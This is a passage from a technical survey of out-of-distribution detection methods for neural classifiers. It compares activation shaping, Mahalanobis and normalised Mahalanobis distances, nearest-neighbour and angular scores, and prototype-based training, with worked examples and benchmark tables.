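Shaped logits can also be used to classify the input, but may do so less accurately. ReAct at the 90th percentile lowered the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%. ASH-S lowered it from 76.1% to 75.0% at p = 90% and to 65.0% at p = 99%. Pruning earlier in the network can reduce accuracy much more. When Djurisic and colleagues applied ASH-S in the third of the network's four blocks, accuracy fell to 5.2%.

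SCALE left accuracy unchanged at 76.2%, and Xu and colleagues present this as guaranteed. The guarantee holds only without a bias, because SCALE multiplies Wh but not b. Suppose Wh is (1, 2) and b is (1.5, 0), so the original logits are 2.5 and 2. Scaling by 3.79 changes them to 5.3 and 7.6, which changes the prediction. This probably happens rarely, since the measured accuracy did not change.

A system can avoid the loss of accuracy by using the shaped logits to decide whether to accept an input and the original logits to classify it, as Sun and colleagues point out. For methods that shape only the last layer, this requires just one more multiplication by W. SCALE's advantage in accuracy therefore matters mainly to users who want a single set of logits for both purposes.

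### Setting the scale for each input

SCALE computes a separate factor for each input but uses the same percentile for all of them. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025) also varies the percentile, using lower ones for inputs that seem unfamiliar and higher ones for inputs that seem familiar. A lower percentile keeps more activations in the denominator of r, which reduces the factor. For the vector h, keeping only the largest activation gives a factor of 14.4, and keeping the largest five gives 3.1.

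AdaSCALE judges how familiar an image is by slightly changing a small share of its pixel values, running the network again and adding up how much the largest activations shift. In a ResNet-50, they shifted more for OOD images than for ID images. Because this sum varies a lot between images, Regmi adds a correction, the sum of the largest activations after the pixel change. The correction tends to be higher for ID images, so it counteracts the first sum and keeps the percentile from varying too much. AdaSCALE then ranks the result among the values for a set of ID validation images and derives the percentile from the rank. Ten validation images are enough.

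By default, AdaSCALE uses a gradient to find the pixels that matter least to the prediction, then perturbs them. Choosing pixels at random worked about as well and needs no backward pass, though it still needs a second forward pass. Unlike ODIN, AdaSCALE uses the perturbation mainly to measure how stable the activations are.

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Regmi reports FPR95 improvements over SCALE of 12.95% on near-OOD data and 16.79% on far-OOD data. These must be relative reductions if SCALE's far-OOD FPR95 was 16.5%, as Xu and colleagues found. AUROC improved by 6.44% on near-OOD data but only 0.79% on far-OOD data.

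Other successors are designed to work on more architectures, since shaping methods that do well on a ResNet-50 often do poorly on other networks. According to Regmi, LTS passes the features through a ReLU, computes SCALE's ratio from the result, and then scales the logits instead of the features. The ReLU makes the ratio meaningful again for signed features, but it discards their negative values. Scaling the logits also scales the bias, so LTS cannot change the prediction. OptFS replaces the clipping or scaling rule with a piecewise constant function of the activation. Averaged over eight ImageNet architectures, AdaSCALE improved on OptFS's FPR95 by 14.94% on near-OOD data and by more than 21% on far-OOD data.

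AdaSCALE's lead does not extend to small images. *DAVIS* (2026) compares it with a new method combined with DICE. On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet-101, the combination had an FPR95 of 15.0%, against 40.0% for AdaSCALE, but on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, AdaSCALE was better by 4.5 points. On CIFAR-100, *Catalyst* (2026) reports 39.5% for its own method combined with ReAct and 58.4% for AdaSCALE. The two papers describe AdaSCALE in identical words and give the same CIFAR-10 figure for it, so they are probably not independent tests. Both also use a restricted set of datasets, so AdaSCALE's 40.0% on CIFAR-10 is not directly comparable with the 12.6% that Xu and colleagues report for SCALE.

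## Gaussian distances and the length of the feature vector

Activation shaping edits the feature vector h and passes the result through the classifier's last layer. Mahalanobis detectors skip that layer and measure how far h lies from each class's training features. They model the features of each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a covariance matrix shared by all classes.

Fitting the model takes one pass over labelled training data. The mean μ_c is the average of h over the training inputs of class c. The shared covariance matrix M is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training inputs, where c is each input's own class. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

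D_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ M⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

and the score is the negative of the smallest one, S = −min D_c(h).

M⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the typical variation in its direction. If l_d is the component of h − μ_c along the d-th principal direction of M, and λ_d is the variance in that direction, the squared distance is the sum of l_d²/λ_d. A deviation of 1 where the variance is 0.01 therefore counts as much as a deviation of 10 where the variance is 1.

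Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced the detector in 2018, using features from several layers. Most later work uses only h.

### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance tends to work well on far-OOD inputs and less well on near-OOD ones. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) investigates why by splitting the distance by direction, with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, OOD images had clearly larger distances than ID images. In the remaining directions, the average distances were about the same, but these directions contributed a large part of the total distance and obscured the difference, and the AUROC was only 75.0%.

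Their fix is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels. If D₀(h) is the squared distance to this background Gaussian, the relative score is

S = −min (D_c(h) − D₀(h)).

D₀ is the same for every class, so it does not affect which class is nearest. Up to constants, the score is a likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and the training data as a whole.

Suppose two classes have means (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a variance of 1 on each axis. The background Gaussian has its mean at the origin and a variance of 10 on the first axis, where the classes differ, but still 1 on the second. An OOD input at (0, 0), halfway between the classes, has a squared distance of 9 to the nearest class mean. An unusual ID input at (3, 3) has the same distance, because it matches its class mean on the first axis but is three standard deviations away on the second. Subtracting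 their background distances, 0 and 9.9, gives relative distances of 9 and −0.9, so the OOD input correctly gets the larger one.

Because of the subtraction, the relative score also cannot flag an input that is abnormal only in directions where the classes don't differ. For example, an input at (3, 30) has a squared distance of 900 and a background distance of 900.9, so its relative distance is again −0.9. This limitation matters little for near-OOD inputs, but far-OOD inputs may well be abnormal in this way.

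The improvement depended on how Ren and colleagues had trained the network:

| Network | ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis AUROC | Relative AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| 1D convolutional network, from scratch | Genomic sequences | 53.1% | 69.0% |
| Vision Transformer, pretrained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| Vision Transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% |
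| BERT, pretrained only | User requests by intent | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | User requests by intent | 97.9% | 97.6% |

Fine-tuning on the ID classes mostly removed the advantage. Ren and colleagues conjecture that it turns most features into ones that distinguish classes, leaving little shared variation to subtract. Genomics was an exception, since the relative score still led by 16 points after fine-tuning. (For another network, BiT, the paper prints identical CIFAR-100 results before and after fine-tuning, so one pair is probably a copying error.)

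The most useful directions are not always those with high variance. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) repeated the analysis on several pretrained models in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*. For a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, the best FPR95 came mainly from the low-variance directions.

### Testing the Gaussian assumptions

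The distance is a sound measure of likelihood only if the features of each class are Gaussian and all classes have the same covariance. Müller and Hein (2025) tested both assumptions in *Mahalanobis++* because the detector's results varied so much between good classifiers. On NINCO, a near-OOD dataset cleaned of ImageNet classes, the detector's FPR95 was 58.2% with a SwinV2-B transformer that classified 87.1% of ImageNet correctly, but 31.3% with a Vision Transformer that classified 84.5% correctly. The Vision Transformer was trained with *augreg*, a carefully tuned combination of augmentation and regularisation.

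Müller and Hein first examined the lengths of the feature vectors. A Gaussian vector with many dimensions has an almost fixed length, because its squared length is a sum of many terms whose fluctuations largely cancel. In samples they drew from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features, length hardly varied within a class. The lengths of the real features varied much more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails. The augreg transformer's feature lengths were roughly what a Gaussian would give.

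Quantile plots showed the same pattern. After the class mean was subtracted from each training feature, the plots compared the sorted values along one direction with those of a normal distribution. Gaussian data would form a straight line. SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, a Vision Transformer trained with a different recipe, had far too many extreme values for a Gaussian, while the augreg transformer stayed close to the line.

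To test the shared covariance, they compared each class's own covariance matrix M_c with M. They first rescaled the features so that the shared variance was 1 in every direction. The matrix A = M^(−1/2)(M_c − M)M^(−1/2) then gives the relative error of the shared variance, which is uᵀAu in direction u. The mean square of this error over all directions in d dimensions is

(2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²) / (d(d + 2)).

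| Network | Raw features | Features divided by their length |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These are averages over the 1,000 classes. Their square roots give the typical difference between a class's variance and the shared variance, which is about 51% in SwinV2-B and 22% in the augreg transformer.

### Why short vectors are accepted

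When classes differ in feature length, those with long features tend to scatter more widely and dominate the shared covariance. The covariance is then too broad for classes with short features, so an input can be far outside such a class's own spread and still get a small distance. The threshold makes this worse because it is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, including many with long features and large distances, which makes it loose for inputs with shorter features.

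Suppose two of a network's classes have means (10, 0) and (0, 2), and the shared variance is 4 on each axis. An OOD input with features (1, 1) has a squared distance of (1² + 1²)/4 = 0.5 from the second mean. Since 95% of a two-dimensional Gaussian lies within a squared distance of 6.0, the detector accepts the input, although its feature vector points 45 degrees away from both means.

Dividing every feature vector by its length moves the input to (0.71, 0.71) and the class means to about (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared Euclidean distance to either mean is 0.59. If the normalised classes have a variance of 0.01 on each axis, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 59, and the detector rejects the input.

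This works only if the variance of 4 comes mainly from other classes with long features, while the class at (0, 2) is compact. If that class itself had a variance of 4, its features would point in almost every direction, and normalising them would not bring them together.

Müller and Hein confirmed the effect of length by multiplying SwinV2-B's features for the OOD images, from NINCO, by a constant while leaving the ID features unchanged. The detector rejected every OOD image at twice the original length and accepted every one at half. It also accepted them all when the constant was zero, which gave every OOD image the same all-zero feature vector. Multiplying by a constant above zero doesn't change a vector's direction, so the change from rejection to acceptance was due to length alone.

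### Mahalanobis++

Mahalanobis++ removes the length before doing anything else. It replaces every feature vector by

ĥ = h / ‖h‖₂,

computes the class means and the shared covariance from the normalised training features, and scores normalised test features with the same formula as before. There is nothing to tune. The normalised features all lie on a sphere, so they cannot be exactly Gaussian, but a high-dimensional Gaussian has nearly constant length anyway. For SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, the quantile plots moved closer to a straight line and the class variances closer to the shared ones.

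Müller and Hein tested normalisation on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers with five OOD sets. It lowered the average FPR95 of the ordinary distance from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved 41 of the 44 models. The best detector in the comparison from outside this family averaged 41.9%. The table gives averages over the 44 models, and its far-OOD row is calculated from the other two rows.

| OOD sets | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative | Relative, normalised |
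|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| Near-OOD (NINCO, SSB-hard) | 62.5% | 52.9% | 58.8% | 53.3% |
| Far-OOD (iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O) | 29% | 23% | 30% | 29% |

Without normalisation, the relative distance improves detection on near-OOD data and slightly worsens it on far-OOD data, as we would expect from the input at (3, 30). With normalisation, it no longer helps on near-OOD data. Subtracting the background distance and normalising the features apparently correct some of the same errors, but normalising does less harm on far-OOD data.

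A ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which compares only the directions of features, improved from 95.5% to 44.5%, and this has a large influence on the average. Without that model, the average improvement falls from 7.6 points to a still substantial 6.6.

Mahalanobis++ improved detection most clearly on noise. Müller and Hein used 17 sets of synthetic images, such as plain black or single-colour ones, and counted a set as failed if the FPR95 reached 10%. A Vision Transformer pretrained with CLIP on images and their captions failed 14 sets with the ordinary distance and none with Mahalanobis++. SwinV2 and ConvNeXtV2 failed ten and five sets with the ordinary distance, and also none with Mahalanobis++. Images with so little in them produce weak activations and short features, which the ordinary distance accepts as in-distribution.

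Mahalanobis++ also spread mistakes on ID images more evenly across classes. For SwinV2-B, the ID images rejected at the 95% threshold came from 634 classes with the ordinary distance and 728 with Mahalanobis++. If rejection were random, with 50 test images per class, about 920 classes would have at least one rejected image. So the shared covariance still fits some classes better than others.

On CIFAR-100, where Müller and Hein tested eight networks, the average FPR95 fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

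### Where normalisation made things worse

Normalisation raised the FPR95 of three models, including two augreg transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The base-size transformer went from 25.7% to 28.3% and the large one from 21.0% to 23.9%. Their feature lengths hardly vary and have no visible relation to the Mahalanobis score, and their class variances already match the shared variance. Normalisation therefore has little to correct, which explains why these models did not improve, but not why their FPR95 rose by nearly three points. Perhaps the small differences in length were informative.

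The cause is the training recipe, not the architecture. Another transformer of the same size, *augreg2*, started from the same pretrained checkpoint but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different augmentations. It classifies ImageNet slightly better, yet its feature lengths vary widely, and normalisation lowered its FPR95 from 54.2% to 38.2%.

Normalisation raised the overall FPR95 of the third model, a ResNet-50, from 49.5% to 52.0%. Müller and Hein do not explain this increase, but they report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. The ResNet-50's FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD data and rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD data. A ResNet-101 also improved on near-OOD data, by 14 points, and got worse on far-OOD data, by six points. In these networks, the length of the feature vector seems to help detect inputs that look very different from the training images.

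Normalisation also removes a useful property of the ordinary distance, which does not change when we rescale a feature because the means and covariance rescale with it. Mahalanobis++ does change, because rescaling a feature changes the direction of the feature vector. In the toy classifier, the rescaling of the second feature that changed GradNorm's ranking also changes the angle between input A's feature vector and the first axis from 18 to 73 degrees.

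### Is length a signal or a nuisance?

Other detectors use the length of the feature vector as evidence of whether an image is in-distribution (ID). *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives the usual argument. Cross-entropy training encourages long features on the training images because they make the logits larger, so features of unseen images should be shorter. The method scores an image by the norm of a feature map from one block of the network, and it selects that block using pseudo-outliers made from ID images. The paper acknowledges that unrecognisable or adversarial images can also activate a network strongly.

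*Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) makes a similar argument but combines the feature vector's length with three angles, because single measures become less reliable as the number of ID classes grows. The GradNorm experiments also support using length, since OOD features were usually shorter than ID features on at least one large ImageNet network.

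Müller and Hein, however, found that the natural OOD images in NINCO often had longer features than ImageNet images across a range of off-the-shelf networks, with and without large-scale pretraining. Only noise and similar far-OOD images tended to have shorter ones. They note that the evidence for short OOD features in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) comes mostly from simple networks trained for much longer than usual.

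*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) replaces the Gaussians with a normalizing flow, a flexible learned distribution, and finds that length is a nuisance for this model too. A clear photograph of a cat can have an unusually long feature vector and so receive a low likelihood, even though cat is a known class. Normalizing the features first substantially improved detection on far-OOD data.

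These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a norm score treats short vectors as OOD, while the ordinary Mahalanobis distance tends to treat them as in-distribution. If OOD features are shorter than in-distribution ones, as with the noise images, length is a useful signal, but the ordinary distance uses it in the wrong direction, so removing it helps. If they are longer, as often on NINCO, a norm score fails and the ordinary distance should benefit from length. Yet normalisation lowered the average FPR95 on NINCO from 53.8% to 42.9%, so the better Gaussian fit must have outweighed the loss of length information.

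This also complicates Müller and Hein's explanation that SwinV2-B does poorly on NINCO because many OOD images have short features. NINCO features can be longer on average and still include many short ones, but then short features are probably only part of the problem, and the badly fitting covariance accounts for the rest.

Feature length is most useful as a score when training has made ID features reliably long, or when the expected outliers are blank or noisy images. It is misleading when known classes differ widely in length, or when the outliers are detailed photographs. A user can measure how much length varies between classes with ID data alone, but needs example outliers to find out whether outlier features are shorter or longer than ID features.

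### Retests and replies

In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) retested Mahalanobis++ on other checkpoints and again found large improvements. Janiak and colleagues found much smaller improvements on the twelve transformers they tested.

| Source | Networks and ID data | Mahalanobis FPR95 | Mahalanobis++ FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Yoon | ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B, ImageNet | 62.9% | 47.4% |
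| Kim and Yoon | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 49.6% |
| Kim and Yoon | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 90.7% | 70.3% |
| Janiak and colleagues | Twelve transformers, ImageNet | 37.2% | 36.0% |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the FPR95 before normalisation. Müller and Hein also tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the same six OOD sets, and its FPR95 fell from 79.5% to 72.9% with normalisation. The two normalised results differ by less than three points, but the two raw results differ by eleven. The checkpoints may differ, and the raw distance may also be numerically fragile. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) notes that the covariance matrix becomes hard to invert accurately when one direction dominates the variance, and gives this as a reason to normalise.

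Kim and Yoon also add a term to Mahalanobis++. An ID input is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances to the classes vary a lot. MahaVar therefore uses

S = −min D_c(ĥ) + α · Var(D_c(ĥ)),

where the variance runs over the classes. This lowered the ImageNet average from 47.4% to 44.7%. Kim and Yoon chose α separately for each network using validation outliers from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test sets, so part of this small gain may come from tuning. The variance alone was a poor score, with an AUROC of 59.9%.

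They justify the term with neural collapse, assuming that the centred class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them. For Euclidean distances from a unit vector v, the variance in that case works out to

4R²‖Pv‖² / (C − 1),

where R is the length of the class means, C is the number of classes and P projects onto the subspace that the means span. A vector midway between two classes lies in this subspace and gets the same variance as one pointing straight at a class mean. In the idealised case, then, the term does not measure how clearly one class is nearest, only how much of the feature vector lies in the space of the class means. A network needs at least C − 1 feature dimensions for such an arrangement. ViT-B has only 768 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its AUROC rose by just 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 for each of the other two networks.

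Several other papers build on the method. *MM++* (2026) applies a single Mahalanobis++ distance to normalised features from several layers. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies the method to tissue images and measures the distance to the predicted class instead of the nearest one, so that each class can have its own threshold. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) uses it on networks trained to place their features on a sphere. Normalising is the natural choice for such networks, so the paper's good results are little evidence of how well the method works on networks trained in the ordinary way.

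Janiak and colleagues' study, revised in March 2026, comes closest to a reply. Normalisation improved results for ten of their twelve transformers, but mostly by less than three points. Their choice of models explains only part of the difference from Müller and Hein's results. For a large DeiT3 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the improvement was 2.4 points in their tests and 4.8 in Müller and Hein's. Two Vision Transformers pretrained on the same dataset got worse, from 35.7% to 38.7% and from 25.3% to 28.2%, much as the augreg models had.

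Janiak and colleagues conclude that no fixed amount of normalisation suits every network. They divide h by ‖h‖^β, as FOLD does, so β = 0 gives the ordinary distance and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied widely between models and OOD sets and was sometimes negative. A negative β exaggerates differences in length.

To choose β without outliers, the method computes two properties of the ID features for each value between −2 and 2. One is the local dimension, the number of directions the features spread in, estimated from each point's 50 nearest neighbours. The other is how steeply the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. The method multiplies the two and picks the β where the product has its most pronounced peak or dip. This lowered the average FPR95 to 35.3%, only 0.7 points below Mahalanobis++, but it removed almost all of the losses on the two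 Vision Transformers, whose FPR95 returned to 35.8% and 25.3%.

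## Angles and neighbours on the unit sphere

Mahalanobis++ fits Gaussians to the normalised feature vectors ĥ, which lie on the unit sphere, but other detectors use the angles between these vectors. They usually measure an angle by its cosine. For two unit vectors, this is their dot product, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

In the toy classifier, the weight vectors of classes 1 and 2 point along the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Inputs A, B and C have features (3, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 3), and their cosines with the nearer axis are 0.95, 0.71 and 0.71. Normalization maps B and C to the same point, so no score computed from ĥ alone can separate them.

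As with Mahalanobis distance, discarding length can prevent mistakes when a detector compares inputs with individual training features. Suppose a class has training features at (5, 0) and (9, 0), which are 4 apart. An OOD input at (2, 2) is only 3.6 from the first, so it is closer to that feature than the two training features are to each other. After normalisation, the two training features coincide and the OOD input is 0.77 away from them.

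Cosines are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Because ReLU features are never negative, the cosines between them aren't either. Two unrelated feature vectors whose entries were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with negative values set to zero, would have a cosine of about 0.32.

### Prototypes and neighbours

A simple angular detector normalises the training features, averages them by class, and normalises each average to get a prototype μ_c. Its score is the highest cosine between ĥ and any prototype. It stores only one vector per class.

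SHE, a related method, takes the dot product of h with the mean feature vector of the predicted class. It doesn't normalise h, so the length of h still affects the score. If the class means were the two axes, SHE would score A and C at 3 and B at 1. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, tested SHE on three far-OOD sets with ImageNet as ID. On a ResNet-50, SHE's average FPR95 was 41.4%, slightly worse than energy's 38.4%. On a Vision Transformer, SHE's average was 27.1%, the best of eleven detectors, while energy's was 85.3%.

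A single prototype describes a class badly when its images form several separate groups. The k-nearest-neighbour detector (KNN), which Sun, Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead stores every normalised training feature. It sorts them by distance from ĥ and uses the distance to the k-th nearest as its score, with the sign reversed:

S = −‖ĥ − ĥ₍ₖ₎‖.

For unit vectors, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so ranking neighbours by distance or by cosine gives the same order. The detector needs no class labels and assumes no particular shape for the classes. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first prevents one stray training image from making an outlier look in-distribution.

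Suppose the toy classifier's training features lie at 0, 5 and 10 degrees from the first axis for class 1, and at 80, 85 and 90 degrees for class 2. A is at 18 degrees, and B and C are at 45. With k = 2, the distance to the kth nearest training feature is 0.23 for A and 0.60 for B and C, so A correctly looks more familiar. With k = 4, A's fourth neighbour belongs to the other class, so its distance rises to 1.02, while B and C have 0.68. The order reverses because k is larger than the number of training images in each class.

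The choice of k often matters little on CIFAR-100. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports similar performance for values of k from 10 to 500. This may be because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class.

NNGuide, a detector from 2023, combines neighbour similarity with a confidence score, usually energy. Writing E for the energy score and xᵢ for a training image, its score is

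S = E(x) · (1/k) Σᵢ E(xᵢ) cos(ĥ, ĥᵢ),

where the sum runs over the k training images with the largest products E(xᵢ) cos(ĥ, ĥᵢ). A test input gets a high score if the classifier gives it a high energy score and it points in the same direction as training images that also have high energy scores. The table assumes that every training image has an energy score of 6.

| Score (higher means ID) | A | B | C |
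|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 6.02 | 2.70 | 6.69 |
| Cosine to the nearer axis | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| KNN, k = 2 | −0.23 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| NNGuide, k = 2 | 35.4 | 13.3 | 32.9 |

Energy alone ranks C above A. Including the neighbours corrects this, and energy in turn separates B from C. But like energy, the NNGuide score changes when the same constant is added to every logit.

### Storage and search

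Storing the features of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 10 GB, at 2,048 numbers per image and four bytes per number. A thousand prototypes with 2,048 numbers each take 8 MB. The stored features may also be a privacy problem if the training data are confidential.

Burapacheep and Li timed the KNN search with an optimised library, excluding feature extraction. It took 336 microseconds per image with all the ImageNet features and 3.6 with a 1% sample. Their own score, which compares each image with only 1,000 prototypes, took 0.27 microseconds. Sampling speeds up KNN, but a 1% sample contains only about 12 images per class, so k has to be much smaller too.

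### A probability density for directions

The von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution is the counterpart of a Gaussian for unit vectors. A class with mean direction μ_c has the density

p(z | c) = Z(κ) exp(κ μ_c·z),

where z is a unit vector and Z(κ) makes the total probability equal to one. The *concentration* κ controls how tightly the vectors cluster around the mean direction. At κ = 0 they are spread evenly over the sphere. At κ = 10 the density in the mean direction is about 19 times the density 45 degrees away.

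If there are C equally common classes, all with the same κ, the density of z is the average over the classes:

p(z) = (Z(κ)/C) Σ_c exp(κ μ_c·z).

Taking the logarithm separates the constant log(Z(κ)/C) from a log-sum-exp term. Dropping the constant and multiplying by the temperature τ = 1/κ gives

S(z) = τ log Σ_c exp(μ_c·z / τ).

Burapacheep and Li call this score *intrinsic likelihood*, or INK. It is the energy score with a temperature, computed from cosines instead of ordinary logits. By their theorem, if all classes are equally common and have the same concentration, S(z) and log p(z) differ only by a positive factor and an additive constant. Both therefore rank inputs in the same order, and thresholding either one can select the same inputs.

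The ranking depends on κ. With the toy classifier's three weight directions as prototypes and κ = 10, A scores 0.95, and B and C each score 0.78. At κ = 1, A scores 1.47, and B and C each score 1.49, because the broad class distributions overlap most between the first two prototypes.

### What the likelihood theorem assumes

The theorem describes the density of feature vectors under the vMF model but does not establish that a real network's features follow that model. Burapacheep and Li therefore train the network to produce normalised features, using a cross-entropy loss whose logits are cosines divided by τ. They acknowledge as a limitation that ordinary classifiers are not trained this way.

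Even this loss, like ordinary cross-entropy, doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit. For example, flipping the sign of the third coordinate in the prototypes (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, 0.6) shifts both logits equally for any z, so the loss stays the same, but the density at (0, 0, 1) changes from high to low. Such a flip is always possible when there are no more classes than dimensions. INK avoids the problem by computing each prototype as a moving average of its class's training features, which connects the prototypes to the data.

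The fitted concentration is also doubtful. Training with τ = 0.1 implies κ = 10. On a 128-dimensional sphere, vectors drawn from a vMF distribution with κ = 10 have an average cosine of only about 0.08 with their mean direction. Using this temperature and a similar loss on CIFAR-10, Ming and colleagues measured an average angle of 21 degrees between image embeddings and their class prototypes, a cosine of 0.93. A vMF distribution would need κ of around 900 to match that. The score may still rank inputs well, but it is the likelihood under a model far more spread out than the actual features.

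The table shows average FPR95 in Burapacheep and Li's tests. CIDER, by Ming and colleagues, also trains normalised features but scores them with KNN. MSP, Mahalanobis and ASH use networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

| Detector | ResNet-50, ImageNet: far | ResNet-50: NINCO | ViT, ImageNet: far | ViT: NINCO | ResNet-34, CIFAR-100: far | ResNet-34: near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.5% | 56.9% | 52.0% | 77.4% | 64.1% | 58.8% |
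| Mahalanobis | 62.9% | 78.8% | 29.6% | 48.8% | 67.9% | 83.9% |
| ASH | 19.5% | 53.0% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 54.1% | 62.0% |
| CIDER | 24.2% | 57.4% | 36.5% | 47.0% | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| INK | 15.3% | 48.2% | 38.6% | 48.9% | 44.5% | 61.8% |

INK did best on the ResNet-50, but on the Vision Transformer an ordinary Mahalanobis detector matched it on NINCO and was nine points better on far-OOD data. MSP was three points better than INK on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100. It is unclear how much of INK's success comes from its score, because INK and CIDER differ in both training and scoring, and INK's ResNet-50 was pretrained with a contrastive loss before 100 more epochs of fine-tuning.

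Burapacheep and Li also extend the score to classes of unequal size by weighting each class's term in the sum by that class's frequency. They tested the weighted score after removing half the training images from five CIFAR-10 classes and ten CIFAR-100 classes. It had a lower average FPR95 than ASH in every case, but they did not compare it with the unweighted score, so the effect of the weights is unknown.

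### Retraining the network for angular scores

CIDER and its successors are training-time methods, though they end with a post-hoc score. Their results are still useful here because they help show how much an angular score depends on the features used to compute it.

CIDER combines two losses. The *compactness loss*, which INK also uses, pulls each training image towards its class prototype. The *dispersion loss* pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. Ming and colleagues argue that OOD images tend to fall between the classes, so wider gaps should make them easier to detect. For example, a fox that lies between cat and dog is further from both when those two classes are further apart.

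They also scored the same trained networks with Mahalanobis distance and KNN, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. The table gives the average FPR95 over five OOD sets for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. SupCon, the supervised contrastive loss, pulls together pairs of images from the same class and pushes other pairs apart.

| Training loss | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 80.2% | not tested |
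| SupCon | 67.2% | 60.2% |
| CIDER | 44.4% | 46.9% |

Changing the loss from SupCon to CIDER lowered FPR95 by 22.8 points with Mahalanobis distance and 13.3 with KNN. Changing the score from Mahalanobis to KNN lowered it by 6.9 points on the SupCon network and raised it by 2.5 on the CIDER network. The loss therefore made a much larger difference than the score, and which score did better depended on the loss. The comparison has no result for KNN on the cross-entropy network, which would matter most to post-hoc users because it would show how well KNN works on an ordinary classifier. The cross-entropy network trained for 200 epochs and the other two for 500, so the loss may not account for the whole gap between it and the others.

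The benefit of dispersion is less clear than this comparison suggests. The compactness loss alone gave an average AUROC of 85.7%, and adding the dispersion loss raised it to 87.7%. AUROC rose by nearly 11 points on LSUN, a set of scenes, but fell by six on Places365. The compactness-only AUROC on Places365, 79.63%, is identical to CIDER's FPR95 on that dataset, so it may be a copying error. Without Places365, the average gain would be four points instead of two. The dispersion loss did not work by itself, with an AUROC of 54.1% and a classification accuracy of 2%.

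Larger angles do not guarantee better detection. For CIFAR-10 networks, Ming and colleagues measured how much further, on average, OOD images were from their nearest prototype than ID images were.

| Training loss | Angle between class prototypes | Angle from ID image to its prototype | Extra angle for OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67° | 25° | 12° |
| SupCon | 76° | 22° | 30° |
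| CIDER | 88° | 21° | 43° |

CIDER comes fairly close to the most even arrangement of ten directions, which would put them 96 degrees apart. It increased the extra angle for OOD images by 13 degrees over SupCon, but its reported AUROC on CIFAR-10 was almost the same, at 97.3% against 97.2% for SupCon with KNN. If an OOD image already scores below every ID image, moving it further away increases the average angle but not AUROC.

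### Several prototypes per class

Suppose half of a class's image embeddings point at 0 degrees and half at 60. The class prototype, their mean direction, is at 30 degrees, so an outlier at 30 degrees matches it perfectly, while every real member of the class is 30 degrees away. Using a separate prototype for each group solves this problem.

*Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) describes PALM, which models each class as a mixture of vMF distributions with six prototypes by default. During training, PALM divides each image's weight among the five closest prototypes of its class while using the prototypes about equally. One loss pulls images towards these prototypes, and another pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

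On CIFAR-100, PALM had an average FPR95 of 28.0% with Mahalanobis distance and 30.2% with KNN, so the choice of score again mattered little. Lu and colleagues report 40.9% for CIDER with KNN, six points better than Ming and colleagues' own result. Variation between training runs could explain much of this difference. Over three runs, CIDER's average FPR95 had a standard deviation of two points, and its FPR95 on one OOD set had a standard deviation of more than eight.

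Retraining helped much less with near-OOD data. Lu and colleagues give these AUROCs on the OpenOOD benchmark:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
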